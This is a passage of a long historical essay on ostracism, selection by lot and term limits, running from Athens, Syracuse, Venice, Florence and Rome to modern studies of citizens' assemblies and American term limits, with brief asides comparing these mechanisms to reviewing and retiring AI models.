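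Damen (2022), in *HIST 1100*, thinks the opponents of Themistocles prepared these ostraka for voters who could not write, and threw the spares down the well when they ran out of supporters. Handing out ready-made ostraka was not necessarily cheating, since voters had to bring their own and a man who wanted Themistocles gone might have been glad to have one. But a man who could not read could not check the name on the ostrakon he was given.

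If Damen is right, nobody used the ostraka from the well, though others from the same batch may have reached the voting. Mattingly matched the handwriting on a cup base found elsewhere to that of one of the writers in the well group. Even if opponents had given out all 190 ostraka from the well, these would have been only about 3 per cent of a vote of 6,000, enough to decide only a close contest. Nobody knows how many other batches there were.

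The ostracism of Aristides shows how a rival could exploit the lack of charges. According to Plutarch, Themistocles spread a rumour that Aristides had done away with the public courts by settling disputes privately, and had made himself a king without a bodyguard. Aristides could have answered this at a trial, but an ostracism gave him no hearing. Beneker notes that the details of the rumour are probably anachronistic, so the story is better evidence of what the procedure allowed than of what Themistocles said.

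The most famous accusation of abuse concerns Hyperbolus. Plutarch says that Hyperbolus persuaded the people to hold an ostracism when Alcibiades and Nicias, the two strongest politicians, were at odds and one of them seemed certain to be exiled. The two men combined their followers and had Hyperbolus exiled instead. The people felt that this made a mockery of ostracism, and never used it again.

The voting rule would have made such a deal fairly easy to carry out, because the two leaders would have needed to control only a minority of the voters. Suppose that 7,000 citizens voted, with 2,800 supporters of Nicias planning to name Alcibiades, 2,600 supporters of Alcibiades planning to name Nicias, and the other 1,600 scattering their votes. Without a deal, Alcibiades would be ostracized. If both leaders asked their followers to name Hyperbolus and only half of the followers did so, 2,700 ballots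 would name Hyperbolus, 1,400 Alcibiades and 1,300 Nicias, and Hyperbolus would be ostracized instead.

They would still have had to get the message to thousands of people without an organised party, and Forsdyke doubts that they could. She also notes that Plutarch is the only source for the manipulation, and she suspects the story is a tale from the fourth century BC. Beneker finds it inconsistent with Plutarch's own view that Athenians ostracised men out of envy, since by Plutarch's account nobody envied Hyperbolus. The claim that disgust ended ostracism may rest only on a joke by the comic poet Plato (not the philosopher) that the law was not made for men like Hyperbolus.

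The historian David Rosenbloom explains the vote against Hyperbolus without a conspiracy. In his view, it was a contest between the old landowning families, to which Nicias and Alcibiades belonged, and men like Hyperbolus who had become rich through manufacturing and trade. Surviving an ostracism could prove that a man was fit to lead. Hyperbolus called for the vote hoping to pass this test, but ordinary citizens still preferred the old families and voted him out. Rosenbloom thinks ostracism then fell out of use because the newly rich came to dominate politics and preferred to fight in the courts.

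Rosenbloom's theory explains why so many people would have voted against Hyperbolus, while Plutarch's story attributes their votes to the orders of two men. But the theory requires inferring a good deal about the motives of a politician whom most surviving writers despised. Collusion between Nicias and Alcibiades remains possible but unproven. On either account, the vote did not settle whether to keep the peace with Sparta, the question that divided them. Both men stayed in Athens, and in 415 the Athenians made them both generals of an expedition to Sicily that ended in the destruction of the whole force.

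### The cost in commanders

Successful generals were among the men most likely to become too prominent, so ostracism tended to deprive Athens of people it would need in a war. When the Persian king Xerxes invaded Greece, the Athenians recalled the men they had exiled during the 480s. Aristides and Xanthippus were generals within about a year, and Aristides worked closely with Themistocles, who had helped drive him out.

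Aristides' return is the best evidence that an ostracised man could come back with his reputation intact. But Plutarch, in *Life of Aristides, 8*, says that the Athenians recalled the exiles mainly because they feared Aristides would join the Persians and take many citizens with him. They had misjudged him, since he had been urging the Greeks to fight for their freedom all along. Their fear was still reasonable, because a city that expels an influential man gives him a grievance and sends him to live where its enemies can reach him.

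Themistocles, who had done most to defeat the Persian navy, spent his last years under the Persian king's protection. After his ostracism he went to Argos, and the Athenians convicted him of treason while he was abroad. He escaped to the Persian court, where he was highly regarded, and died at Magnesia in what is now Turkey. His ostracism made the treason charge much harder to fight, because an ostracised man could not appear in an Athenian court, though the Athenians might have prosecuted him anyway.

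Cimon's story is happier but less certain. Plutarch says that he came to the battle of Tanagra in 457 to fight the Spartans and prove he was not their friend. Pericles then saw that the people wanted Cimon back and proposed the decree that recalled him.

Other exiles had less success. Megacles came home and probably had to leave again within ten years, and Hyperbolus died before his term was over. Kuokkanen notes that few ostracised men returned and recovered their position. Ten years was a large part of a political career and gave former supporters time to find another leader.

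### Petalism in Syracuse

Syracuse, the largest Greek city in Sicily, tried a version of ostracism in about 454 BC and soon gave it up. The story comes from Diodorus, a Sicilian historian of the first century BC, and Barbato examines it in detail in *Political Conflict in Diodorus Siculus*. A man named Tyndarides gathered a following among the poor and made them his bodyguard. The Syracusans took this as an attempt at tyranny, put him on trial and sentenced him to death. When his followers tried to rescue him, the leading citizens seized and killed them along with him.

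The Syracusans passed a law to discourage further attempts at tyranny. It was called petalism, from the Greek word for a leaf, because each voter wrote the name of the citizen he thought most powerful on an olive leaf. The man with the most votes went into exile for five years.

According to Diodorus, the law at Syracuse drove out the most important men, and others of their class withdrew from public life to avoid being exiled too. They looked after their estates and turned to luxury. Demagogues took their place, along with sycophants, who made a living from malicious prosecutions. Civil conflict increased, and the Syracusans eventually repealed the law.

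Barbato gives good reasons to treat Diodorus's account with caution. Eleven times in his history, Diodorus describes a political conflict between "the most respectable" citizens and another group, usually to teach a moral lesson. The decline of good men into luxury is another of his favourite themes. He wrote four centuries after the event, probably relying on an earlier Sicilian historian, Timaeus. The law and its repeal are probably historical, but the neat chain of causes between them may reflect Diodorus's moral views more than events in Syracuse.

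If the outline is right, exile from Syracuse lasted five years, half the Athenian term, but apparently did more damage. This was probably because the Syracusans used it more often. Diodorus writes as if they exiled one leading man after another, whereas an Athenian politician after the 480s could expect years to pass without an ostracism. The Syracusans may have made this worse by voting for the most powerful citizen, since a city always has one and exiling him only puts the next man in his place.

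Syracuse later fell to a tyrant, Dionysius. He was in power by the time of the treaty with Carthage that Livius reproduces in *Diodorus on the Sicilian peace of 405*, about half a century after petalism began. He had won over the people by accusing his fellow generals of treason, while the citizens whom Diodorus calls the most respectable spoke against him. Petalism might not have stopped him even if it had still been in force, because a popular man on his way to tyranny can survive such a vote, and his supporters can use it to exile the people who are warning against him.

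### Constant's objection and the replies to it

Benjamin Constant called ostracism "a revolting iniquity", an objection that did not depend on whether it worked. His *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns* distinguishes two kinds of freedom. For the ancients, freedom meant a share in collective power. Citizens debated war and peace, passed laws and judged their officials, but the community could do as it liked with any one of them. For modern people, freedom means above all that nobody, including a majority, may arrest, exile or mistreat them at will. Constant granted that Athens, as a trading city, left its citizens far more personal freedom than Sparta did, but he took ostracism as proof that even an Athenian was at the mercy of his fellow citizens.

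Constant demanded a court conviction before any exile. He argued that an assembly that exiles a man for the public good injures that good, which depends on respect for the law and its safeguards. He called ostracism "legal arbitrariness" because it followed a legal procedure but had no rule about what conduct justified exile. An Athenian could not make himself safe by obeying the law, because the voters did not need to find that he had broken it.

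Ten years of ostracism was a heavy penalty for a man whom nobody had convicted of anything, even though he kept his property. Defenders of ostracism call it mild, and letting him keep his property does answer Constant's complaint that exile tears an owner from his possessions. But Constant also said that exile separates a husband from his wife, a father from his children and a merchant from his trade.

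The other common reply is that the Athenians could reverse an ostracism. *Pruning of the People* quotes a later Greek orator, Aelius Aristides, who thought it nobler to go into exile and be called back than never to go. But an ostracised man had no right of appeal. The known early recalls came when Athens was at war, so a man whom the Athenians had exiled unfairly but did not need could expect to serve the full term.

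A stronger defence of ostracism is to compare it with the mass exiles it replaced. Constant's standard works only where courts are strong enough to restrain powerful men and independent enough not to serve them. Without such courts, insisting on a trial may leave the matter to whoever has more armed followers. This is a reason to prefer ostracism to civil war, but it no longer applies once a city has working courts, as Athens did by the fourth century.

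Zhang (2021), in *Ostracism and Democracy*, argues that the wish to banish powerful figures from politics can be a sign of a healthy democracy, particularly when rivals no longer accept each other as legitimate. Zhang uses the Athenian example to defend the efforts to bar Donald Trump from social media and future federal office after a mob stormed the US Capitol in January 2021. However, supporters of those measures pointed to things Trump had said and done, he could answer them, and he would have stayed in his own country. The measures were therefore easier to defend against Constant's criticism than an Athenian ostracism, which could exile a man for ten years without his learning why.

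## What did choosing officials by lot achieve?

In 487/6 BC, the year after they ostracised Hipparchus, the Athenians stopped electing their nine archons and began to draw them by lot from 500 men nominated by the local districts. They ostracised Megacles in the same year. Ostracism and the lot both weakened the old aristocratic families. Ostracism removed a leader, and the lot stopped his friends from counting on winning the chief magistracies while he was gone. No ancient writer says that anyone planned the two together.

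Drawing lots was much older than democracy. Demont (2010), in *Allotment and Democracy in Ancient Greece*, notes that the Greek warriors in the *Iliad* prayed to the gods and shook lots in a helmet to decide who would fight Hector. In the *Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle says the lawgiver Solon had archons drawn by lot in the early sixth century BC, from forty candidates whom the tribes had selected. Demont finds this plausible, but a draw among forty men of good birth suited an aristocracy. In his view, sortition became democratic only as the Athenians drew from a wider group. Eventually they chose the candidates for archon by lot too.

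### How the lot worked in Athens

By the fourth century BC the Athenians drew lots for almost all routine offices, several hundred posts a year. Aristotle lists the treasurers of Athena, the market inspectors, the men who ran the prison, and ten city commissioners whose duties included capping the fee for hiring flute-girls at two drachmas. Most of these officials worked on boards, often of ten, so colleagues could make up for a careless or stupid member. They usually served for a year and could not hold the same post again.

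The most important body chosen this way was the Council of Five Hundred, to which each of the ten tribes sent fifty men. It prepared the Assembly's business, and the Assembly could vote only on matters the Council had already considered. Each tribe's fifty members took charge of daily affairs for a tenth of the year. Every day they chose a new president by lot, who kept the state seal and the keys to the treasuries for a night and a day and could never hold the post again. In a year of 354 days, about seven in ten councillors therefore had a turn. Nobody could sit on the Council more than twice.

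The Athenians used a machine, the kleroterion, for some of these draws. The surviving examples are stone and date from about 164 BC, but Demont thinks the ones in use two centuries earlier were probably wooden. The front had columns of slots for tickets with the candidates' names. An official poured black and white dice into a tube and let them out one at a time, and each die decided whether a whole row of candidates was chosen. The dice were more likely balls, according to *Kleroterion Rekonstruktionsbericht* (2023), a report on a digital reconstruction.

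Suppose 100 men from one tribe want to serve as jurors and the courts need 30 of them. Their tickets fill 20 rows of five, and the archon puts in 6 white dice and 14 black ones. If the first die is white, the five men in the top row serve. If it is black, they take back their tickets and go home. Each man has a 30 per cent chance of serving.

The Athenians worked hard to prevent cheating. They even chose the man who hung up the tickets by lot, because someone who did the job regularly might have learned to fix the result. Another draw assigned each juror to a court, and he carried a coloured staff that would show if he had entered the wrong one.

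A man chosen by lot for an office still had to pass an examination. The examiners asked a future archon who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tombs stood, whether he treated his parents well, and whether he had paid his taxes and done his military service. They then invited anyone present to accuse him. These questions tested whether he was a respectable citizen, not whether he could do the job. When his year ended, he submitted his accounts to auditors, who were also chosen by lot. If a jury convicted him of embezzlement or taking bribes, he had to pay ten times the sum.

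### Why the Athenians still elected generals

The Athenians never stopped electing their military commanders. In *Constitution of the Athenians*, wrongly attributed to Xenophon, an unknown critic of the democracy observes that ordinary people did not want to be given generalships or cavalry commands by lot, because everyone's safety depended on how well the commanders did. He thought the people understood their own interests here. Aristotle adds the treasurer of the military fund, the managers of the festival fund and the superintendent of the springs to the elected posts. These exceptions suggest where Athenians thought a mistake would do too much harm. *Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* (2009) also favors election when a few people must make important decisions.

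Generals were also exempt from the ban on holding an office twice, so the Athenians could keep a good one. But the exemption also gave ambitious men a way to stay in power. Once archons were chosen by lot, a politician who wanted lasting influence was better off as a general or as a speaker in the Assembly, and Pericles built his long dominance on both roles. The lot kept men like him from accumulating power in the offices it covered, but the Athenians could still use ostracism against those who held power elsewhere.

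The Athenians had another check on generals that was closer to a modern suspension. Aristotle reports that the Assembly voted ten times a year on whether the generals were doing their duty. A general who lost this vote stood trial, and if the jurors acquitted him he returned to his command. The citizens could thus stop a commander on suspicion and leave proof to a court, whereas an ostracised man got no trial.

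### Why factions found the lot hard to beat

The main argument for the lot is that nobody can plan for an office he may not get. A rich man can help a friend win an election and expect favours afterwards, but he cannot do this if officials are chosen by lot. He can try to bribe the winner later, but by then he has only a year to recover his money. The people of Heraea adopted the lot to stop canvassing.

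Caserta, Pluchino and colleagues argue in *Why lot* that the short terms mattered as much as the draw. Because members of the Athenian Council changed every year, they had little time to build reputations or trade favours, so they could not easily form lasting blocs. The turnover also made agreement slower and harder to reach. Caserta and colleagues also connect the lot with Cleisthenes' new tribes, each of which combined men from the city, the coast and the interior, so a tribe's fifty councillors were unlikely to share a local patron.

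This explains the incentives convincingly, but posts filled by lot can still be sold. The Athenians once let the demes, their local districts, fill some of these posts, until the demes began selling them. They then moved most of these draws up to the tribes, where having more candidates presumably made a sale harder to arrange.

A council of strangers may also be bad at defending itself. When the oligarchs took over in 411, they entered the council chamber with hidden daggers, paid the councillors for the rest of their term and told them to leave. The councillors took the money and left. An elected council might have done no better against armed men, but what kept factions out of the Council also left it without leaders who could organise resistance.

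### The charge of incompetence

Xenophon, a pupil of Socrates, reports an accuser's complaint that Socrates taught young men to despise the constitution by asking why Athenians chose officials by lot when nobody would choose a ship's pilot, a builder or a flute-player that way. The comparison has force, since a bad official can do more damage than a bad flute-player. But in a passage that Demont quotes, Xenophon's Socrates says that the true rulers are those who know how to rule, and he dismisses men "elected by just anyone" along with those chosen by lot. His objection therefore applies equally to most democratic elections.

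Defenders of the lot could reply that inspecting market weights did not require rare talent. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates notes that the Athenian system assumed every citizen had some competence in public affairs. Mogens Herman Hansen goes further and argues that Athenians used the lot to prevent any official from leading the state. A brilliant official would have been a danger because officials were meant to carry out what the Assembly decided.

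Other Greek critics worried that chance might give an office to someone who wanted to overthrow the democracy. The examination before office gave some protection, because an accuser could come forward, but a discreet enemy of the democracy could pass it. In *Laws*, Plato thought a city needed some use of the lot to avoid the anger of the many, but he wanted as little as possible. In his imaginary city, the citizens would elect six rich men and then draw three of them by lot to be the commissioners who looked after the city.

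The Athenian record gives the critics only limited support. The city lost its war with Sparta under elected generals, and the Assembly chose to send the disastrous expedition to Sicily. Athenians used the lot to choose the officials who ran their markets, prison and accounts, and they kept doing so for generations. But they did not fill the hardest jobs this way, so their experience cannot show how well a general chosen by lot would have done.

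### How Venice chose its doge

Italian cities began choosing officials by lot again in the Middle Ages, usually to calm their factions. Caserta and colleagues cite a 1233 statute of Parma whose stated purpose was to avoid quarrels. Parma and Venice chose electors by lot, and the electors then voted. Florence voted first on who was fit for office, then drew names from those who passed.

The Venetians used the most elaborate version, a series of lots and votes, to choose their doge, the head of state, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The doge served for life. First, members of the Great Council aged thirty or over drew lots for thirty places, with at most one per family. A second draw cut the thirty to nine. These nine then named forty men, each of whom needed the approval of at least seven of the nine.

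Leaving aside the rule about families, a faction with 30 per cent of the seats in the Great Council had about a 0.4 per cent chance of winning seven of the nine places, which would have let it choose all forty names by itself. But it had a 54 per cent chance of winning at least three places, which was enough to veto any name. Even a faction with half the seats would have won seven places only about one time in eleven. The first round therefore favoured men whom several groups could tolerate.

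The Venetians then cut the forty to twelve by lot, and the twelve elected twenty-five. They cut the twenty-five to nine, again by lot, and the nine elected forty-five. A last lottery cut the forty-five to eleven, who elected the forty-one who chose the doge, by at least twenty-five votes. A man who wanted to buy the office could not know whom to pay until the end, when the electors were behind locked doors. Because the last stage was a vote rather than a lottery, the electors could still pick somebody able.

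*How to prevent leadership hubris?*, by Berger, Osterloh and colleagues, cites the economic historian Avner Greif, who contrasted centuries of stability in Venice with the civil wars of Genoa, where selection by lot arrived much later. The contrast fits the theory that choosing officials by lot promotes stability, but it is weak evidence because the two cities differed in many ways. The Venetians also had other ways to restrain a doge, including councillors who watched him and an oath that listed what he could not do. And the nobles closed the Great Council to most outsiders from 1297, so the lot shared out power only within a ruling class.

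### How Florence lost control of the bags

Florence adopted its system in 1328, after the death of the city's lord, the Duke of Calabria. The chronicler Giovanni Villani wrote that the citizens wanted a government that would rid them of factions. A committee voted in secret on each proposed citizen, and officials put the names of those who passed into leather bags. Every two months they drew names from the bags to fill the nine seats of the Signoria, the city's chief executive. Caserta and colleagues note that if a man's name was drawn, his relatives could not hold the same office.

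The draw protected only the last step in choosing the Signoria. Such short terms and so many names should have kept any family from dominating it, but two groups learned to influence the earlier steps.

The first was the Guelf party, which had begun as the pope's supporters in his wars with the emperor. It had already defeated its rivals, the Ghibellines, but in 1358 its captains obtained a law that made it easy to accuse a citizen of Ghibelline sympathies. They could rely on witnesses to a man's reputation and did not have to prove that he had done anything. They then "warned" him not to accept office, and he risked prosecution if he did. By Machiavelli's count, they had warned more than 200 citizens by 1366.

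Like ostracism, a warning sidelined a man on suspicion but let him keep his property. It was milder in that he could stay at home. But thousands of Athenians voted in an ostracism, while a few party captains decided on a warning. The Athenians could remove only one man a year, for a fixed term, and the Guelfs had no such limits. They could use warnings against personal enemies and newly rich families who threatened their share of offices. In June 1378 the victims and their allies took revenge, and crowds burned the houses of leading Guelfs. The wool workers seized the government a month later.

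The Medici were subtler. In 1433 their rivals persuaded a friendly Signoria to exile Cosimo de' Medici, the head of a banking family. A year later, the draw happened to produce a Signoria that favoured him and called him home. His supporters then made sure they would not depend on luck again. The officials who filled the bags, the *accoppiatori*, had previously sorted the names that passed the vote. The Medici gave the job to loyal men and, for much of the next sixty years, had them handpick the few names that went into the bags for the Signoria. Florentines still watched an official draw names every two months, but the outcome hardly mattered, because every man in the bag was acceptable to the Medici.

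The Florentines expelled the Medici in 1494. Berger and colleagues report that a reform of 1497–99 then expanded the pool of possible officeholders from about 200 members of the richest families to roughly 3,200 citizens. The larger pool was harder to pack, but somebody still had to decide who belonged in it. A panel drawn by lot to review AI models would have the same weakness if a developer or a ministry controlled the list of candidates.

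### Modern tests

Berger and colleagues wanted to know whether people who owe their position partly to luck are less likely to abuse it. They borrowed their method from the University of Basel, where powerful families had interfered in the appointment of professors. Under a 1718 law, the university shortlisted at most three qualified candidates and chose one by lot.

The researchers divided 864 students in Zurich into 144 groups of six and gave everyone a 30-question general-knowledge quiz. In a third of the groups, the top scorer became leader. In another third, the leader was drawn by lot from all six members, and in the rest, from the three top scorers. The leader then chose one of four ways to divide some money. The fairest gave all six people 210 units each. Of the two selfish options, one gave the leader 270 and the others 130 each, and the other gave the leader 370 and the others 10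 each. The group's total fell from 1,260 units under the fairest split to 420 under the most selfish.

The effect depended on whether leaders overestimated or underestimated their own scores. Among leaders who overestimated their score by about four answers, Berger and colleagues estimate that 42.3 per cent of outright winners chose a selfish split, compared with 32.4 per cent of those drawn from all six and 10.2 per cent of those drawn from the top three. Among leaders who underestimated their score by about three answers, the order reversed, with estimates of 14.6 per cent for outright winners, 26.7 per cent for those drawn from all six and 55.2 per cent for those drawn from the top three.

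The actual numbers of leaders are small. In the table below, the counts in the last two columns follow from the published regression results.

| How the group got its leader | Selfish choices by overconfident leaders | Selfish choices by other leaders | Selfish choices by all leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 11 of 28 | 4 of 20 | 15 of 48 |
| Lot among all six | 6 of 17 | 8 of 31 | 14 of 48 |
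| Lot among the top three | 3 of 25 | 10 of 23 | 13 of 48 |

Across all leaders, the selection method made almost no difference to honesty, but it did affect competence. Top scorers answered nearly seven more questions correctly than their followers, while leaders drawn by lot from the best three answered about three and a half more. An organisation that could not tell which candidates were overconfident would therefore have lost about half of its leader's advantage by using the lot, and gained almost nothing in honesty.

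Berger and colleagues reply that chief executives tend to be more narcissistic than students, so selection by lot might restrain them more, which is possible. They also asked 168 other students which split was fair, and only 7 per cent of those judging outright winners approved of a selfish split, so the winners were probably not just taking what people thought they had earned. But the session lasted about 45 minutes, and a leader who has just won a quiz may behave differently from one who has spent twenty years rising to the top of a company. The researchers did not predict how the underconfident leaders would behave and left the explanation to later studies.

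Simulations also offer some support for the lot. *Accidental Politicians* (Pluchino, Garofalo and colleagues, 2011) modelled a parliament of 500 members who propose laws and vote on them. With two disciplined parties, it passed about 70 per cent of proposals, but their average benefit to society was close to zero. With only independent members chosen by lot, it passed about 2 per cent, nearly all of them very good. A mixture of party members and independents scored highest when the share of proposals passed was multiplied by their average benefit. Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions that party members approve anything their own side proposes, while members chosen by lot always judge for themselves and can see exactly how much good a law would do.

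Governments today use the lot mostly to choose citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question for several weekends and make recommendations. An assembly of 160 people in British Columbia proposed a new voting system in 2004. Nearly 58 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the 60 per cent it needed. Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens and an appointed chair. In 2017, 64 per cent of its members voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and in 2018 about 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The assembly came close to the public's decision on a question that elected politicians had avoided for years.

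In 2019 James Fishkin and other researchers brought together more than 500 randomly selected American voters for a long weekend to discuss issues such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals, while a control group that stayed at home changed much less. These results suggest that people chosen by lot can handle difficult subjects if they have time and good information. They provide little evidence about whether such people would take bribes or abuse their power, because most assemblies only give advice and few people have a reason to bribe them. A Swiss proposal would have gone further by drawing the country's federal judges by lot from a pool of qualified candidates, but about 68 per cent of voters rejected it in 2021.

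Modern organisers also have to guard the list from which they draw. Most people invited to an assembly decline, so organisers usually adjust the final draw to match the population in age, sex and region. In 2018 the Irish assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of at random. The polling company suspended the recruiter, and the seven members left the assembly.

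## What have term limits and forced rotation achieved?

The Athenian ban on holding the same post twice was an early form of term limit. Kousser, in *Term Limits and the Dismantling of State Legislative Professionalism*, quotes Aristotle's ideal of setting "all over each and each in turn over all". Caserta and colleagues attribute the exception for the Council of Five Hundred, where a man could serve twice, to a shortage of eligible men. The Athenians would have needed 500 new councillors every year if nobody had served more than once, but only 250 if everyone served twice.

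Athens exempted generals, its most important officials, from term limits, which let Pericles serve for fifteen years running. The Athenians relied instead on electing generals every year. In 430 BC, with plague in the city and the war against Sparta going badly, they removed Pericles from command and fined him, then soon elected him again.

### Rome's yearly consuls

The Romans also limited their commanders' power by electing two consuls a year to lead the government and the armies, each able to block the other. According to the historian Livy, a law of 342 BC barred anyone from holding the same office twice within ten years. Several men became consul again sooner during the wars that followed, so either the law was looser than Livy thought or the Romans set it aside when they needed a good general. In about 151 BC they banned second consulships.

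A consul's one-year term was too short for a long campaign. In 326 BC, when Publilius Philo's consulship ran out during a siege near Naples, the Romans let him keep his command as a proconsul, someone who acted in place of a consul. They did this routinely as their wars moved further from Italy. A consul still left office on time, but he might keep his army for years.

In an emergency, a Roman consul could, on the Senate's advice, name a dictator, who outranked every other official but had a single task and at most six months to do it. In the most famous story, Cincinnatus left his farm, defeated the enemy and resigned after sixteen days. The Romans appointed dozens of dictators before 202 BC, then none for 120 years. As far as the sources show, none of those early dictators used the post to seize lasting power.

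### How the Roman limits gave way

In 105 BC, migrating tribes from the north destroyed two Roman armies at Arausio, in what is now southern France. The voters wanted Marius, the best general available, although he had been consul only two years earlier. Plutarch says they argued that the law against returning to office so soon had been set aside for the public good before, when an earlier generation wanted Scipio as consul. They elected Marius for 104 and each of the next four years. His defeat of the last invaders in 101 ended the emergency that had justified the exception, but he still served as consul in 100.

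Marius' rival Sulla did more damage. In 88 BC, the assembly transferred Sulla's eastern command to Marius, and Sulla marched his army on Rome. After winning a civil war in 82, he had himself made dictator with no time limit and published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. He then restored the ten-year gap between consulships, set minimum ages for office, and retired. But Romans had seen him take the power to write those rules by force. In 70 BC, Pompey became consul at 35 without holding any of the lower offices first. In 52, he became sole consul, only three years after his previous consulship.

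Julius Caesar was more careful about the interval. He had been consul in 59 BC and planned to return in 48, the first year the law allowed. Meanwhile, he commanded an army in Gaul for nearly ten years. His enemies threatened to prosecute him once he gave up this command, so he wanted to keep it until he became consul again. Historians disagree about how serious the threat was. When the Senate ordered him to disband his army, he invaded Italy. He became dictator for eleven days in 49, then for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 for life. Senators murdered him a few weeks later.

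The Romans abolished the dictatorship after Caesar's death, but that did not bring back the republic. His heir Augustus never took the title of dictator. He collected the powers of several offices without holding the offices themselves, so the limits on those offices did not apply to him.

The exceptions were only partly to blame. Rome's limits lasted for centuries, and they failed when soldiers had come to depend on their generals for land and pay. A stricter rule about consulships would not have stopped Sulla's army. Still, each exception made the next one easier to defend. Caesar's case also shows that the limits themselves can be dangerous, because a man who expects to be ruined when he leaves office has a strong reason to stay.

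### What officials do in their last term

Rome is a single case, but modern governments provide many more. Some American states let a governor serve one term, others two, and others any number, and several have changed the rule. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared governors from 1950 to 1986 who could run again with those who could not. They reasoned that only a governor who wants another term has to protect his reputation. They found that taxes and spending changed when the limit applied, but only under Democrats, and that state incomes fell in those periods.

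When they extended the data to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011) offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*. A term limit removes the incentive to please voters, but a governor in a second term has already won re-election and learned the job. If a study groups all term-limited governors together, these two effects can cancel out.

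Invented numbers make their model easier to follow. Suppose that half of new governors are competent. A competent governor who works hard always gets good results, a competent governor who does not gets them seven times in ten, and an incompetent governor never gets them. Voters re-elect only governors with good results.

Under a one-term limit, no governor has a reason to work hard, so the chance of good results is 35 per cent (half of 70). Under a two-term limit, competent governors work hard in their first term if they think a second is worth the effort, which raises the chance in that term to 50 per cent. Everyone who reaches the second term is competent but stops working hard, so the chance in that term is 70 per cent. With no limit, re-elected governors always succeed because they are competent and keep working hard.

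Alt and colleagues measured the two effects in 14 states that moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, mostly in the 1960s and 1970s. They compared first-term governors who could not run again with other governors in those states.

| Governors | State spending per person | State taxes per person | Cost of borrowing | Economic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First term, could run again | about 5% lower | about 4% lower | 0.06 points lower | 0.7 points higher |
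| Second term, could not run again | about 4% lower | about 3% lower | 0.07 points lower | 0.5 points higher, but possibly by chance |

Governors in the first row had won as many elections as those they were compared with, so the difference should come from incentives. Governors in the second row had the same weak incentives as their comparison group, so the difference should come from ability and experience. The two differences are nearly equal, which explains why the effect faded in the earlier work. By the 1990s almost all term-limited governors were in a second term, and they performed about as well as newcomers who could still run.

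The comparison has weaknesses. Lower taxes and spending count as good performance only if voters want them, which Alt and colleagues infer from research on how people vote. A governor who spent more on schools because he no longer feared the voters would look worse on this measure. Borrowing costs and growth are harder to dispute as measures of performance. Many of the 14 states were in the South, but results there were mostly similar to those elsewhere. A state might also have changed its rule to keep a popular governor, but excluding the governors in office when the rule changed increased most of the estimates. The researchers could not separate the effects of experience and ability, because nobody gets a second term without winning an election.

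Brazilian mayors may serve at most two consecutive terms, and the federal government chose municipalities by lottery for audits of how they had spent federal money. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the audit reports and found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who could not. Some of the gap could reflect experience, since second-term mayors have had longer to learn how to misappropriate money. But they have also won two elections. If voters reject corrupt candidates, second-term mayors should be more honest than average, so the comparison could equally understate the limit's effect on corruption.

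Smart and Sturm show in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that voters can be better off under a two-term limit than under none, even though the limit weakens re-election incentives. A politician who badly wants another term may hide what he really believes. A two-term limit makes re-election less valuable, so he is more likely to follow his own preferences in his first term, and voters who dislike them can replace him. A one-term limit doesn't have this benefit because voters have no chance to act on what they have learned.

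### Where the influence went

Between 1990 and 1995, 21 American states adopted term limits for their legislators, usually of six to twelve years in each chamber. Voters proposed nearly all of them, since few legislators wanted to limit their own time in office. Courts or legislators later cancelled the limits in six states, including Idaho, where legislators repealed them over the governor's veto.

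The limits produced turnover. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reports that the share of new members in state legislatures had fallen from more than half in the 1930s to under a quarter in the 1980s. *Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (Moncrief, Niemi and Powell, 2004) found that limits halted this decline. In Michigan's lower house, 60 per cent of members were new in 1998.

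But the people who left often stayed in politics. Kousser cites a count in California in which 50 to 69 per cent of assembly members who had reached their limit ran for another office. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper rose by 150 per cent between 1994 and 2002. *The effects of term limits on state legislatures* (Carey, Niemi and colleagues, 2006) surveyed legislators in all 50 states and found that term limits had almost no effect on the demographic background or ideology of the people who won office. Elections did not become more competitive either, perhaps because strong challengers waited for the sitting member to leave.

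The limits also changed who had influence. An earlier survey by Carey, Niemi and Powell suggested that power was moving from majority-party leaders to governors and possibly to legislative staff. The 50-state survey confirmed the shift to governors and civil servants, and found that committee chairs had lost influence too. These findings rest on what legislators said about their own influence, and a new member may feel powerless for other reasons. Kousser and John Straayer found firmer evidence in budget records from selected states. They concluded, in a passage that Niemi and Rulison quote, that limits had caused "a significant erosion of legislative independence".

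Term limits both helped and hurt lobbyists. New legislators knew less and relied more on lobbyists for information, but they were more suspicious of them. A lobbyist who had spent years cultivating a powerful chairman also had to start again with someone else. Staff benefited from the new legislators' lack of knowledge too. In California, bills became broader and more complex after the limits took effect, possibly because staff did more of the drafting. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that the resulting laws were better or worse.

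Legislatures responded by training new members and hiring more experienced staff. Some states also loosened their limits. California and Arkansas let legislators spend all their permitted years in one chamber. In *Evaluating the Effects of Term Limits on the Michigan Legislature*, the Citizens Research Council of Michigan thought this change would give members time to learn their committees' subjects. Michigan's voters approved a similar change in 2022.

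Limiting one group's terms increased the influence of others who had no limit, some of them unelected. A civil servant with thirty years' experience can gain power without seeking it when everyone who is supposed to supervise him has been there for less than six years.

### What a fixed limit avoids

Despite these drawbacks, term limits and forced rotation remove people without anyone having to accuse or disgrace them. A published retirement date for an AI model has the same advantage. Rivals cannot use a term limit to remove a particular person, as they could with ostracism, although they can shorten the limit while he is in office.

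A limit is also easy to check. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, observe that anyone can tell when a president's time is up by counting, and they contrast this with vaguer promises. China's government regularly violates the free speech clause of its constitution without amending it, but when Xi Jinping wanted more than two terms as president, the legislature changed the text first, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour.

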